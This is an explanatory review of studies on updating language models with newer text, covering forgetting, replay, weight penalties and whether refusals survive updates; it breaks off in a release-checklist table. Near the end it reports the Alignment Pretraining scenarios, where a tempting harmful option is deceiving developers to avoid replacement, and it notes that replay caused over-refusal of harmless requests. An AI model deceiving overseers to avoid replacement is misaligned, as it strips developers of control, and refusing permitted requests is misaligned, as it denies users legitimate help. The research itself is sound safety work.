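| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Change in macro-F1 after the cutoff | Change in macro-F1 before the cutoff | Became right / became wrong |
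|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 | 253 / 131 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 160 / 142 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 | 206 / 156 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 215 / 167 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 | 181 / 132 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 107 / 118 |

On average, macro-F1 rose by 0.043 on questions from after the cutoff and by 0.027 on those from before it. Both gains are statistically significant, but they somewhat overstate the benefit of updating, because the researchers tried several learning rates and reported the best one for each model. Still, three Qwen3 models gained between 0.03 and 0.05 on questions from after the cutoff without a learning-rate search. Alibaba publishes no cutoff for these models, so the researchers assumed the end of 2023.

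General ability barely changed on average. Every model's mean score across thirteen standard tests stayed within 0.01 of the original. Some individual scores shifted more, so the average is a poor guide for a developer whose product relies on one skill. OLMo2-1B gained 10 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, and lost 7 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. OLMo2-7B gained 5 points on BoolQ but lost 6 on CommonsenseQA and 4 on arithmetic.

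### Counting gains and losses question by question

An average can also stay level while a model swaps one set of correct answers for another. Öncel and colleagues therefore compared each answer before and after the update. They called a change from wrong to right acquisition and a change from right to wrong forgetting. Across 191 pairs of measurements, covering different models, learning rates and training sets, the two rose together:

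$$\text{forgetting} = 0.60 \times \text{acquisition} + 0.025$$

Both are fractions of all the questions. According to this line, a model has to correct about 6% of its answers to break even, and for every 10 further answers it corrects, it loses 6 that used to be right. OLMo2-7B corrected 253 of every 1,000 true-or-false answers about events after the cutoff. The line predicts a loss of 0.60 × 0.253 + 0.025 = 0.177, or 177 answers per 1,000, but the model lost only 131, for a net gain of 122.

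Many of these changes probably come from guessing. If a model guesses the answers to 1,000 true-or-false questions both before and after an update, about 250 answers will change from wrong to right and about 250 from right to wrong, even though the model has learned and forgotten nothing. OLMo2-7B got only 54% of the true-or-false questions right before its update, so it was often close to guessing. Guessing also makes acquisition and forgetting rise together, since an update that disturbs more answers produces more changes in both directions. The net gain is therefore more informative than either count, and the 0.60 doesn't mean that a model forgets six facts for every ten it learns.

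### How much of the gain was new knowledge

The results don't clearly show that the models learned the news. Learning it should have raised accuracy mostly on questions from after the cutoff, but OLMo2-1B's true-or-false accuracy rose by 7 points on questions from before the cutoff and 4 points on those from after it. The results for OLMo2-7B are inconsistent. In the question-by-question counts, its accuracy rose by 16.7 points on the earlier questions and 12.2 on the later ones, but in the paper's accuracy figures the rises are about 7 and 9.

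Other tests by Öncel and colleagues support the same conclusion. The 0.028 gain described earlier, on events later than any of the models' training text, is about two thirds of the average gain on questions from after the cutoff. The models also gained no more on questions taken from articles in the training text than on other questions. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had not simply memorised pages, but it also suggests that training on an article did little to teach the models its facts.

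The clearest evidence is an experiment in which they updated Llama 3.2 3B in three rounds, each with six months of newer text.

| Questions about | Original | After text from early 2024 | After text from late 2024 | After text from early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 |
| January–June 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| July–December 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
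| January–June 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 |

After training on text from early 2024, the model improved by 0.024 on questions about that period and by 0.059 on questions about early 2025, which its training text had not yet covered. The 0.059 gain was almost three quarters of its eventual gain on early 2025. Repeated runs of the same update differed by up to 0.015, so the smaller differences in the table mean little, but the 0.059 gain is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

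The update may have supplied useful background, or it may have made the models better at answering this type of question. Gemma 3 1B shows signs of the second effect. On true-or-false questions from after the cutoff, its macro-F1 rose by 0.11 but its accuracy by only 4 points, which suggests that the original model favoured one answer and the updated model did so less. Separating these effects would have required training copies of the models on the same amount of text from before the cutoff.

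The models were also unintentionally retrained on old material, which explains the lack of forgetting. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new. The rest were pages that earlier crawls had already visited, though some had changed since. Öncel and colleagues argue that real updates work this way, because outsiders can't tell which pages a model has already seen, and removing duplicates across crawls lowers the quality of the data. That is fair for a broad web crawl, but a company that trains only on its own new documents doesn't get this protection against forgetting.

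In the three-round experiment, the score on 2020–2023 ended where it began, and the final model matched one updated on all the text at once. T5, by contrast, had forgotten more when its update came in two rounds. The researchers didn't retrain any model from scratch, so their results can't show how an updated model compares with a new one.

### Settings that changed the result

No single learning rate suited every model. Gemma 3 1B did best on Daily Oracle at 0.00003, but at ten times that rate it did slightly worse than the original model. Öncel and colleagues recommend about 0.00003 for learning facts, but OLMo2-1B did slightly worse than the original model at nearly that rate and clearly better than it at 0.000001. A developer should therefore test a wide range of learning rates.

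They also report that Gemma's general ability kept improving at rates that damaged its factual answers. Most of that improvement came from three tests. Its score on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose from 43% to 86%, while its arithmetic got worse. The OLMo2 and Llama models all scored at least 92% on SciQ before their updates, so Gemma may mainly have learned to handle the test's format.

Training on more text helped little. Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B did no better with a larger set of 40 billion tokens, selected with a less strict quality filter, than with the 6 billion, and OLMo2-1B did only slightly better. Seven passes through the smaller set gave Gemma about the same score as one. The scores of the two models checked during training levelled off within the first third of the run. Öncel and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but they didn't compare equal amounts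 of better and worse text, so their experiment shows only that adding lower-quality text brought little benefit. If the gains came mainly from practice rather than from new facts, that would also explain why they stopped early.

LoRA worked about as well as training all the weights, provided its rank was at least 128. For Llama 3.2 3B, macro-F1 on questions after the cutoff rose from 0.484 to 0.540 with full training and to 0.534 with LoRA at rank 256. LoRA saved memory but not time, because the computer still has to run the whole network.

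Models that had already been trained on more text for their size tended to gain less. Llama 3.2 1B had been trained on 7,260 tokens per parameter and was the only model to get worse. OLMo2-7B had been trained on 555 and gained the most. The pattern could be chance, since there were only six models and Llama 3.1 8B was a clear exception. It could also reflect differences in the models' design and training data.

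Some of the improvement remained after post-training. After the same supervised fine-tuning, OLMo2-7B averaged 53% on Daily Oracle with the update and 48% without it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52% to 54% in its updated versions and 51% without an update. When preference optimisation was added, the updated OLMo2-7B kept its lead over the non-updated model, but the updated versions of Llama scored 51% to 54%, compared with 53% without an update.

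### When the loss falls but recall doesn't improve

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They chose 100 people and places and collected 9,171 Wikipedia pages about them from a public dataset used to train OLMo 7B, one of their models. They replaced every page with its latest version, then used LoRA to train three assistants on the updated pages for ten passes.

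After each pass, they asked ten questions about each person or place and measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. They also tested general skills with MMLU and with SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning.

| Model | Perplexity after 2 / 10 passes | Recall: original / 2 / 10 passes | General tests: original / 2 / 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 8.28 / 7.65 | 41% / 45% / 35% | 64% / 54% / 56% |
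| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.16 / 5.56 | 52% / 52% / 51% | 72% / 54% / 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.66 / 10.30 | 30% / 35% / 40% | 50% / 36% / 26% |

Perplexity improved steadily in all three models, but recall did not. OLMo learned a little and then forgot more than it had learned, so a developer who picked its checkpoint with the lowest loss would have got the one with the worst recall. Llama 3.1 8B learned almost nothing. The smallest model did keep most of its gain in recall through the tenth pass, but its general skills collapsed.

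Training for longer eventually reduced recall. Mousavi and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B for 100 passes on only the 100 main pages. Recall rose from 30% to a peak of 37% to 38% after three to five passes, then fell to between 20% and 23%. All three models did better with the right page in the prompt than after any of the updates.

One remedy for forgetting was a penalty that kept the model's outputs close to the original model's. It protected general skills but allowed little learning, and OLMo's recall rose by only 2 points over ten passes. A looser penalty, which compared the model only with its state one pass earlier, gave OLMo the best result of the several remedies tested. After two passes, the model's recall had risen 8 points and its general score had fallen 4.

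The researchers also conclude that models learn mainly about subjects they have already read about often. But the researchers count a subject as learned only when recall reaches 60%, and less familiar subjects started further below that level. Average recall rose about as much for less familiar subjects as for familiar ones. Even the "low-frequency" names include Rafael Nadal and Michelle Obama, so the experiment provides no evidence about truly obscure subjects.

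### Why the two studies disagree

Öncel and colleagues trained on billions of tokens of varied text, whereas Mousavi and colleagues trained on the same pages ten times. Repetition probably explains part of the decline, since it also hurt T5. It can't explain the whole decline, because general skills fell during the first pass.

The starting model probably matters more for that early fall. Öncel and colleagues trained base models and tested most of them without any post-training. Mousavi and colleagues trained finished assistants on plain text, which can undo some habits learned in post-training, including refusing harmful requests. Their test required single-letter answers. In one run, Llama 3.2 1B scored 21% on SocialIQA, where guessing among the three options would get 33%. A score that low suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form, not just that it had forgotten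 how to reason about people.

The questions differ as well. A model can get a true-or-false or multiple-choice question right through better background knowledge or a lucky guess, but to produce a name it has to know the fact itself. The Wikipedia questions also mix changed and unchanged facts, so a score that stays the same could mean that the model learned nothing or that it forgot as much as it learned.

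No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. For now, it's safer to apply the optimistic result only to updates like those that produced it, in which a base model made very few passes over a broad web crawl. A narrow update should include replay from the start.

### Why replay works better than a penalty

Chen and colleagues describe replay as widely used in continual pretraining and often effective. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) try to explain why by analysing a single-layer transformer, a reduced version of the type of network behind current language models. The model stores a value for how strongly each token in a question supports each possible answer. Training moves these values towards the frequencies in the training text. If that text covers only new people, answers about earlier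 people have a frequency of zero, and the model drifts towards forgetting them completely.

A common penalty adds a cost for moving weights away from their old values:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + c\,(m_1 d_1^2 + m_2 d_2^2 + \dots)$$

Here $d_1$ is how far the first weight has moved, $m_1$ is that weight's estimated importance for the old data, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. A weight with an importance near zero ends up where training on the new text alone would have taken it. According to the analysis, old knowledge about a token survives only if every weight linking it to a possible answer counts as important, which is unlikely in a model that stores many facts. Otherwise, the penalty slows forgetting but doesn't change where the model ends up.

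Replay changes the destination. If $\alpha$ is the share of new text, the frequency of answer *o* after token *s* becomes

$$P_s(o) = (1-\alpha)\,P_s^{\text{old}}(o) + \alpha\,P_s^{\text{new}}(o)$$

Suppose a certain employer follows a certain first name in 4% of the old biographies and in none of the new ones. Its frequency drops to zero without replay and to 0.4% with 10% replay. This tenfold reduction applies equally to all the old answers, so the rest of the person's name can still identify the right one.

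To test this, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on biographies of 20,000 new ones. The table shows how often the model got the first token of an answer right. Before training on the new people, it scored about 95% on the original ones.

| Second stage of training | Original people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| New biographies only | 25% | 95% |
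| With a penalty, at three strengths | 13% to 23% | 93% to 95% |
| 10% replay, covering all the original people | 94% | 96% |
| 10% replay, covering half of them | 83% | 96% |
| 10% replay, generated by the model itself | 63% to 65% | 95% to 96% |

The penalty worked no better than no protection, while 10% replay prevented almost all the forgetting. Replay also helped with people it didn't include. If the half included in replay scored 94%, the other half must have scored about 72% to give an average of 83%.

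Wang and colleagues generate replay text by prompting the original model with short snippets of the new text, chosen because they receive the most attention from the model. They then train on the output. This recovers part of the benefit, but some of the output is made up. In one test, it included nonsense about a species of crab.

The researchers also trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of legal text. Without replay, the models scored 22% and 24% on the parts of MMLU unrelated to law, no better than guessing. With generated replay, they scored 40% and 42%.

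The T5 results partly support the theory, because the penalty hardly protected unchanged facts there either, and replay protected them slightly more. Replay did badly overall because it interfered with replacing outdated facts. That problem can't arise with the invented biographies, because no one in them changes jobs. The researchers could also replay data about every person, whereas a developer can replay only a tiny sample of a real corpus.

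A strong enough penalty prevents forgetting, as it did for Mousavi and colleagues, but it also prevents most of the learning. In TiC-LM, a penalty on changing important weights reduced forgetting somewhat, though much less than replay did.

### Whether small models forget more

Yıldız, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* that smaller models both learn and forget the most during continual pretraining. They moved models from one subject area to another, not from older text to newer. Models specialised better when similar subjects followed each other, but when the subjects were not arranged that way, a random order gave better final performance.

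Model size had no consistent effect on forgetting in the updates with newer web text. OLMo2-1B lost more of its correct answers than OLMo2-7B, but Llama 3.2 1B lost fewer than Llama 3.2 3B. In both pairs, the smaller model had also seen far more training tokens per parameter, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of earlier training. A developer who tests an update on a small model so can't assume that a larger one will forget more, or that it will forget less.

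## Whether safety behaviour survives an update

A developer who updates an assistant wants it to learn about the past year and still refuse the requests it refused before. Training on new text can weaken those refusals, even if all of the text is harmless, because it changes the weights that the refusals depend on. How many refusals survive seems to depend largely on whether the developer updates the finished assistant or the base model it was built from.

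There are three ways to combine newer text with post-training:

1. Train the finished assistant further on the new text.
2. Update the base model, then repeat post-training.
3. Update the base model, then add back the difference between the old assistant's weights and the old base model's weights.

Training the assistant further needs only its weights. Repeating post-training needs the instruction and preference data, which the makers of Llama, Qwen and other leading open-weight models keep private. Adding back the difference needs both old versions of the model, but no post-training data and almost no computation.

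Most of the experiments below test a model with lists of harmful requests. They report either the refusal rate or the share of requests for which the model gave harmful help, here called the compliance rate.

### Training the finished assistant further

In an early test, described in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) collected about two million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024. They trained the assistant version of Llama 3 8B on up to a billion tokens of this text, then gave it prompts with checkable instructions, such as a minimum length. The original assistant followed every instruction in 35.3% of the prompts. That fell to 29.2% after 100 million tokens of news and 22.6% after a billion. Its MMLU score rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.5%, and its score on a test of truthfulness didn't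 change. The model had kept its general knowledge but lost some of the behaviour that post-training had added, though the researchers didn't measure refusals.

The evidence on refusals comes from domain fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an assistant on examples from one field. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an assistant from 2023, on medicine, then law, then computer code. Each round used LoRA and made three passes through 5,000 ordinary examples. After each round, they calculated a safety score by averaging the refusal rate on 200 harmful requests, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of social bias. They later added rounds on finance and science.

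| Method | Original | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The order of the first three subjects hardly mattered. With ordinary fine-tuning, the score after three rounds was between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. The score of a second assistant, Mistral-7B-Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2.

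These falls are hard to believe. Refusal makes up a third of the score, so a model that went from refusing everything to refusing nothing would lose only 33.3 points. With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama lost 66.5 points over five rounds. Truthfulness and bias must therefore have worsened by about 100 points between them, yet the model's MMLU score had dropped by only 1.3 points after three rounds. Guo and colleagues also attribute the slower decline in the last two rounds to the refusal rate approaching its floor, as if the score measured refusal alone. Other studies support the direction of the result, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

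SafeAnchor, their remedy, works in four steps:

1. Before training, use 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that most affect safe answers.
2. During training, remove the part of each step that lies along those directions.
3. Add a penalty for changes in the model's outputs on the safety examples.
4. After each subject, test refusals on a separate set of requests. If the rate has fallen by more than a twentieth, train briefly on the safety examples again.

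If *g* is the gradient from the new examples and the columns of *V* are the protected directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the second step replaces *g* with

$$\tilde{g} = g - VV^{\top}g$$

In two dimensions, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), removing the component along that direction leaves (0, 4). The model can still learn, but only in directions that matter little for safety. Applying this strictly lowered scores on the subject tests by 4.4 points, so the method keeps part of that component in layers where it seemed less important.

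This step accounts for most of the benefit. Using it without the output penalty or the extra safety training gave a score of 82.4 after three rounds, compared with 85.2 for the full method, or 93% of the original score. The model averaged 61.4 on the three subjects, compared with 62.7 after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Replaying safety examples

Replay is a simpler form of protection. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues gave a Llama 2 base model safety training with 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned it on one of three harmless tasks: mathematics, judging whether film reviews were positive, or writing code. The table shows compliance with harmful requests after fine-tuning, followed by the score on the task.

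| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |
| Merging the safety and task updates | 16.0% / 22.8 | 2.2% / 90.4 | 9.3% / 14.6 |
| Matching the safe model's internal activity | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
| Replay with output matching | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |

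Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the model's safety behaviour by very different amounts depending on the task. The model complied with two thirds of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics, but with one in sixteen after fine-tuning on film reviews. A developer therefore can't assume that an update is safe just because an earlier update on different material was.

Replay with output matching was the best all-round method. Before fine-tuning, the developer stores some harmful prompts along with the safe model's output scores for every possible next token. Training then minimises

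$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)-z\rVert^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the current model's output scores for a stored prompt *x*, *z* is the safe model's scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The stored examples amounted to only 5% of the task data, or 250 for mathematics. The method cost between 1 and 3 points on the tasks.

Replay can also make a model overcautious. In a harder version of the experiment, a tenth of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful answers. The model with replay complied with 2% to 6% of harmful requests, but it refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Matching the safe model's internal activity kept these mistaken refusals to 1% to 3%, but the protection collapsed when a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful.

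Guo and colleagues found that mixing in safety examples helped much less, even after one round. Their score includes truthfulness and bias, which refusal examples may do little to protect. They also trained only on the text of the safe answers, while Alssum and colleagues matched the old model's full set of output scores, which contains more information about its behaviour.

### Domain fine-tuning is a poor guide to yearly updates

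None of the refusal results so far comes from updating a model on newer text. The domain examples are mostly questions with answers, so they train the model to do what the user asks. News articles contain no requests, but training on them may still weaken refusals by pulling the assistant back towards the behaviour of a base model.

The amount of training also differs: a few thousand examples repeated three times teach a narrow skill, whereas a yearly update may take one pass through billions of tokens on many subjects. The variety might reduce the damage, but the larger number of training steps might increase it. Training on plain text disturbed post-training in two experiments. Jindal and colleagues found a loss of instruction-following after training on news, and Mousavi and colleagues found that assistants trained on Wikipedia pages scored lower on general tests. Neither result shows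 how many refusals disappear.

No study discussed here updated an assistant several times on successively newer general text and tested its refusals after each update. A good test would train one copy of the assistant on successive half-years of web text, as Öncel and colleagues did with a base model, and a second copy on older text as a control.

### Repeating post-training on an updated base model

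A base model has no refusal training to lose, so updating it before post-training avoids much of the problem. Öncel and colleagues found that some of the new knowledge also survives post-training. However, an updated base model may respond differently from the original to the same safety training.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested this with OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They took a checkpoint from early in its pretraining, after 49 billion tokens, and trained six copies for another 500 million tokens, each on a different kind of text. Every copy then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal, and the same preference optimisation, which rewarded helpful answers and didn't target safety. A seventh copy skipped the extra pretraining and went through only these last two stages.

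| Last 500 million tokens of pretraining | Refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning | Points lost in preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 87.6% | 37.8 |
| Educational web text | 89.5% | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 |

The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. The three models refused about equally often after supervised fine-tuning, so tests at that stage would have missed the difference that appeared after preference optimisation, when their refusal rates were roughly 50%, 57% and 64%.

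The control suggests that the extra pretraining did no harm. The model with more web text started with a slightly higher refusal rate than the control, and its rate fell by 5.6 points less. Most of the loss came from preference optimisation, which all three models went through. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic also lowered refusal rates, by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model, although both learned the arithmetic equally well. A developer who repeats post-training should therefore include refusals in the later stages too and measure the refusal rate after the final stage.

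The text a model was trained on last affected its refusals more than the overall mix of text did. In a further test, two copies of the model were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the copy trained on the safety text last, and by 35.9 points in the copy trained on it first. Putting the safety text first is the closest the experiment comes to a real update, because a developer who adds a year of web pages to an existing model also puts ordinary text after any earlier safety text. If the result holds for larger models, each update should end with some safety text.

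That is a big "if". The benefit of safety text shrank as the starting model became more thoroughly trained:

| Tokens before the final 500 million | Final text as a share of earlier training | Points of refusal saved by safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |

The difference of 3.0 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. After 4 trillion tokens, the web-text model still refused about 85% of harmful requests at the end of post-training, far more than any of the models from the early checkpoint, and the safety text made no useful difference.

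Lu and colleagues attribute the fading to the size of the final portion relative to earlier training. When they kept the early checkpoint but used only 5 million tokens, the benefit also nearly vanished. This ratio varies widely in real updates. Öncel and colleagues used 6 billion tokens, about 0.04% of Llama 3.1 8B's original training, while NVIDIA used 300 billion, nearly 4% of its model's. The larger update is in the range where the final text might matter, but the experiment didn't test a proportionally large final portion on a heavily trained model.

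The model trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, and its average score on four general tests was 0.9 points lower. A separate classifier measured little or no difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. Some of the refusals that the safety-trained model kept were probably just caution.

### Adding back the difference between assistant and base

A developer without the post-training data can try to reuse its effect. Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{assistant}}$ be the weights of the old base model and the assistant made from it, and $\theta'_{\text{base}}$ the weights of the base model after continual pretraining. The new assistant is

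$$\theta'_{\text{assistant}} = \theta'_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{assistant}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The calculation treats each weight separately. If a weight was 0.50 in the old base model, 0.53 in the assistant and 0.46 in the updated base model, it becomes 0.46 + 0.03 = 0.49. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\theta'_{\text{assistant}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + (\theta'_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

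so the result is the same as adding the base model's update to the old assistant. This works only if the two changes don't interfere much with each other. It differs from training the assistant directly, because the update is calculated on the base model, where no post-training exists for it to damage.

Jindal and colleagues tried the method in their 2024 experiment with Llama 3 8B. The table compares the original assistant with the two updated versions, each trained on another billion tokens of news. All figures are percentages.

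| Test | Original assistant | Assistant trained further | Updated base plus difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with every instruction followed | 35.3 | 22.6 | 37.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| School mathematics | 75.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| School mathematics, strict answer matching | 75.0 | 55.4 | 49.5 |
| Truthfulness | 51.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| Average of 16 measures | 62.9 | 58.0 | 63.1 |

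Adding the difference restored instruction-following and slightly improved most other scores. The exception was the mathematics score under strict matching, which fell, probably because the model still reached the right number but often didn't give it in the required format. A product that passes a model's answers to other software could therefore break even though the average score looks good.

The comparison doesn't include an updated base model that went through full post-training again, so it can't show how much is lost by taking the shortcut. The researchers also didn't test the finished assistant on events in the news articles, so it is unclear how much of the new knowledge it had. Developers have to test refusals separately from other skills. The difference contains everything that post-training changed, including refusals, so there is no obvious reason why instruction-following should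 carry over and refusals should not, but Lu and colleagues found that refusals can disappear while other skills stay the same.

The method also works better between some model generations than others. Adding the difference from Llama 3.1 to the older Llama 3 base model gave an average score of 64.3, better than the 62.9 of Llama 3's own assistant. But with Qwen models at 1.5 billion parameters, adding the difference from Qwen 2.5 raised the Qwen 2 base model only from 48.1 to 48.5, below the 49.7 of Qwen 2's own assistant. The models may have been too small, or the weights of the two generations too far apart. The method is unlikely to work at all after retraining from scratch, because the weight at a given position serves a different purpose in a network that starts from different random weights.

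A related technique merges an assistant that has already been trained further with its original version. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, trained three assistants with 7 to 24 billion parameters on German medical web pages, making two passes through about 5 billion words. They then blended each one with the assistant it came from. The simplest blend takes a point on the straight line between the two:

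$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + t\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

With *t* at one half, the merged model keeps half of every change. The researchers used a version that follows an arc instead of a straight line and varies *t* between layers. Unlike adding back the difference, blending weakens the update to recover the old behaviour.

Merging did not reduce medical knowledge here. The version based on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.1% on four German medical tests before training, 64.9% after training and 65.3% after merging. The other two models also scored at least as well after merging as before, though the differences were within the margin of error. Merging restored the ability to follow instructions, but the merged models sometimes mixed languages and gave longer answers. The medical tests don't measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so this result supports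 merging as a way to recover usefulness but doesn't yet show that it recovers safety.

### Teaching safety during pretraining

Refusals might last longer if the model learned about harm before post-training began. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tested this on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones with explanations and context. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into short lessons about why the harmful behaviour is wrong. After pretraining, they gave every model the same kind of safety fine-tuning, followed by harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

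| Pretraining text | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With harmful pages rewritten | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With harmful passages also tagged | about 8% |

Before the mathematics training, all the finished assistants complied with almost no harmful requests. They differed only after this further training, which is also what a developer does when updating an assistant. Filtering out every harmful page made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the model never learned to recognise what it should refuse. Filtering the new text for an update may therefore not protect refusals.

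Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, using the safety-pretrained model that Maini and colleagues had released and an ordinary model of the same size. Both models received the same safety post-training. After one pass through the mathematics examples, the compliance rate rose from 0.16% to 0.80% for the safety-pretrained model and from 2.58% to 14.16% for the ordinary one.

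But the safer model was much less capable. It averaged 27.4% on four general tests, compared with 48.0% for the ordinary one, and its MMLU score of 26.6% was barely better than guessing. Maini and colleagues reported no such loss, but they compared models they had trained themselves in the same way. Shang and colleagues used an ordinary model from another team, so the gap may reflect other differences in training. The gap also makes the safety result harder to interpret, since a weak model may fail to give harmful help because it can't.

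To get the safety without the weakness, they used the small safe model as a teacher. The ordinary model writes an answer, and at each token the training program compares its probabilities, *p*, with the teacher's, *q*. It then reduces the total difference:

$$L_{\text{safety}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{v} p_l(v)\,\ln\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

where *l* is the position in the answer and *v* is a possible next token. The training also includes ordinary instruction data to maintain general skills. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the resulting model complied with 5.2% of harmful requests, about a third of the rate without the teacher, and it kept its general ability. It was important to correct answers that the student had written. Training on the teacher's answers gave a compliance rate of 15.5%, no better than ordinary safety post-training.

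The benefit was smaller for larger students from another model family. For Llama 3 8B, compliance after fine-tuning was 11.9% with the teacher and 16.7% without it. Even so, the method might carry safety training over to a model retrained from scratch, because it transfers behaviour through probabilities and doesn't need matching weights.

Developers may be able to get some of the same benefit without retraining from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios with two options, one of them harmful but tempting, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being replaced. An ordinary base model chose the harmful option 45% of the time. When about 1% of the pretraining text consisted of invented documents about AI systems that behaved well in such situations, the rate was 9%. On scenarios that the documents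 didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates on the first set of scenarios were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model trained with the invented documents.

Training on these documents only after pretraining produced most of this effect. The researchers continued training a fully pretrained model for a billion tokens, half from invented documents and half from replayed text. After post-training, it chose the harmful option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such documents throughout. Developers could therefore use a continual pretraining run to add this kind of text as well as newer facts. Adding it lowered the average score across seven general tests by 2 to 4 points.

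These figures measure which option a model picks in a written scenario, and a model that picks well can still help with a harmful request. The experiment also used only one training run of each kind. The result agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that the last part of pretraining can affect what post-training achieves. However, Lu and colleagues saw the effect fade in a heavily trained model, and Tice and colleagues didn't test a model trained on trillions of tokens.

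Retraining from scratch gives developers the most freedom to use these methods, because they can include safety text throughout pretraining. But it discards the old model's refusals, so developers have to rebuild them through post-training. Even if they use the same post-training data, they can't rely on the old model's test results.

### Choosing a route

A developer with the original post-training data should normally update the base model and repeat post-training. This costs more than the alternatives, but it restores refusals, so the developer doesn't have to hope that they survived the update. The developer can also add safety text near the end of the pretraining update and compare the result with a copy trained without it. If the copy without safety text does just as well, the text isn't worth the unnecessary refusals it causes.

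Most people who update an open-weight model don't have that data. If the maker has published both the base model and the assistant, the developer can first try adding back the difference between their weights, which takes little compute, and then do a small amount of safety fine-tuning if refusals have dropped. If only the assistant is available, the developer can record its outputs on a few hundred harmful prompts before the update and replay them during training. The recorded set should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that the model keeps answering them.

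Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so it can't train away a model's refusals, though the documents it adds to a prompt can still influence the answer. This is another reason for an organisation that needs only a modest number of new facts to try retrieval before updating the weights.

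## Testing and releasing an updated model

However an organisation updates its model, it should compare the new version with the old one before users depend on it. Most organisations rent a model through a programming interface, so their updates usually come as new versions from the provider. They can't inspect the model's weights or training data, so they have to judge it by its answers. Testing the answers also suits an organisation that has trained the model itself or changed its document index.

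### What to check before release

| Check | What to ask | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| New knowledge | Questions about events after the old cutoff, including facts that replaced older ones | The model still gives the old answer |
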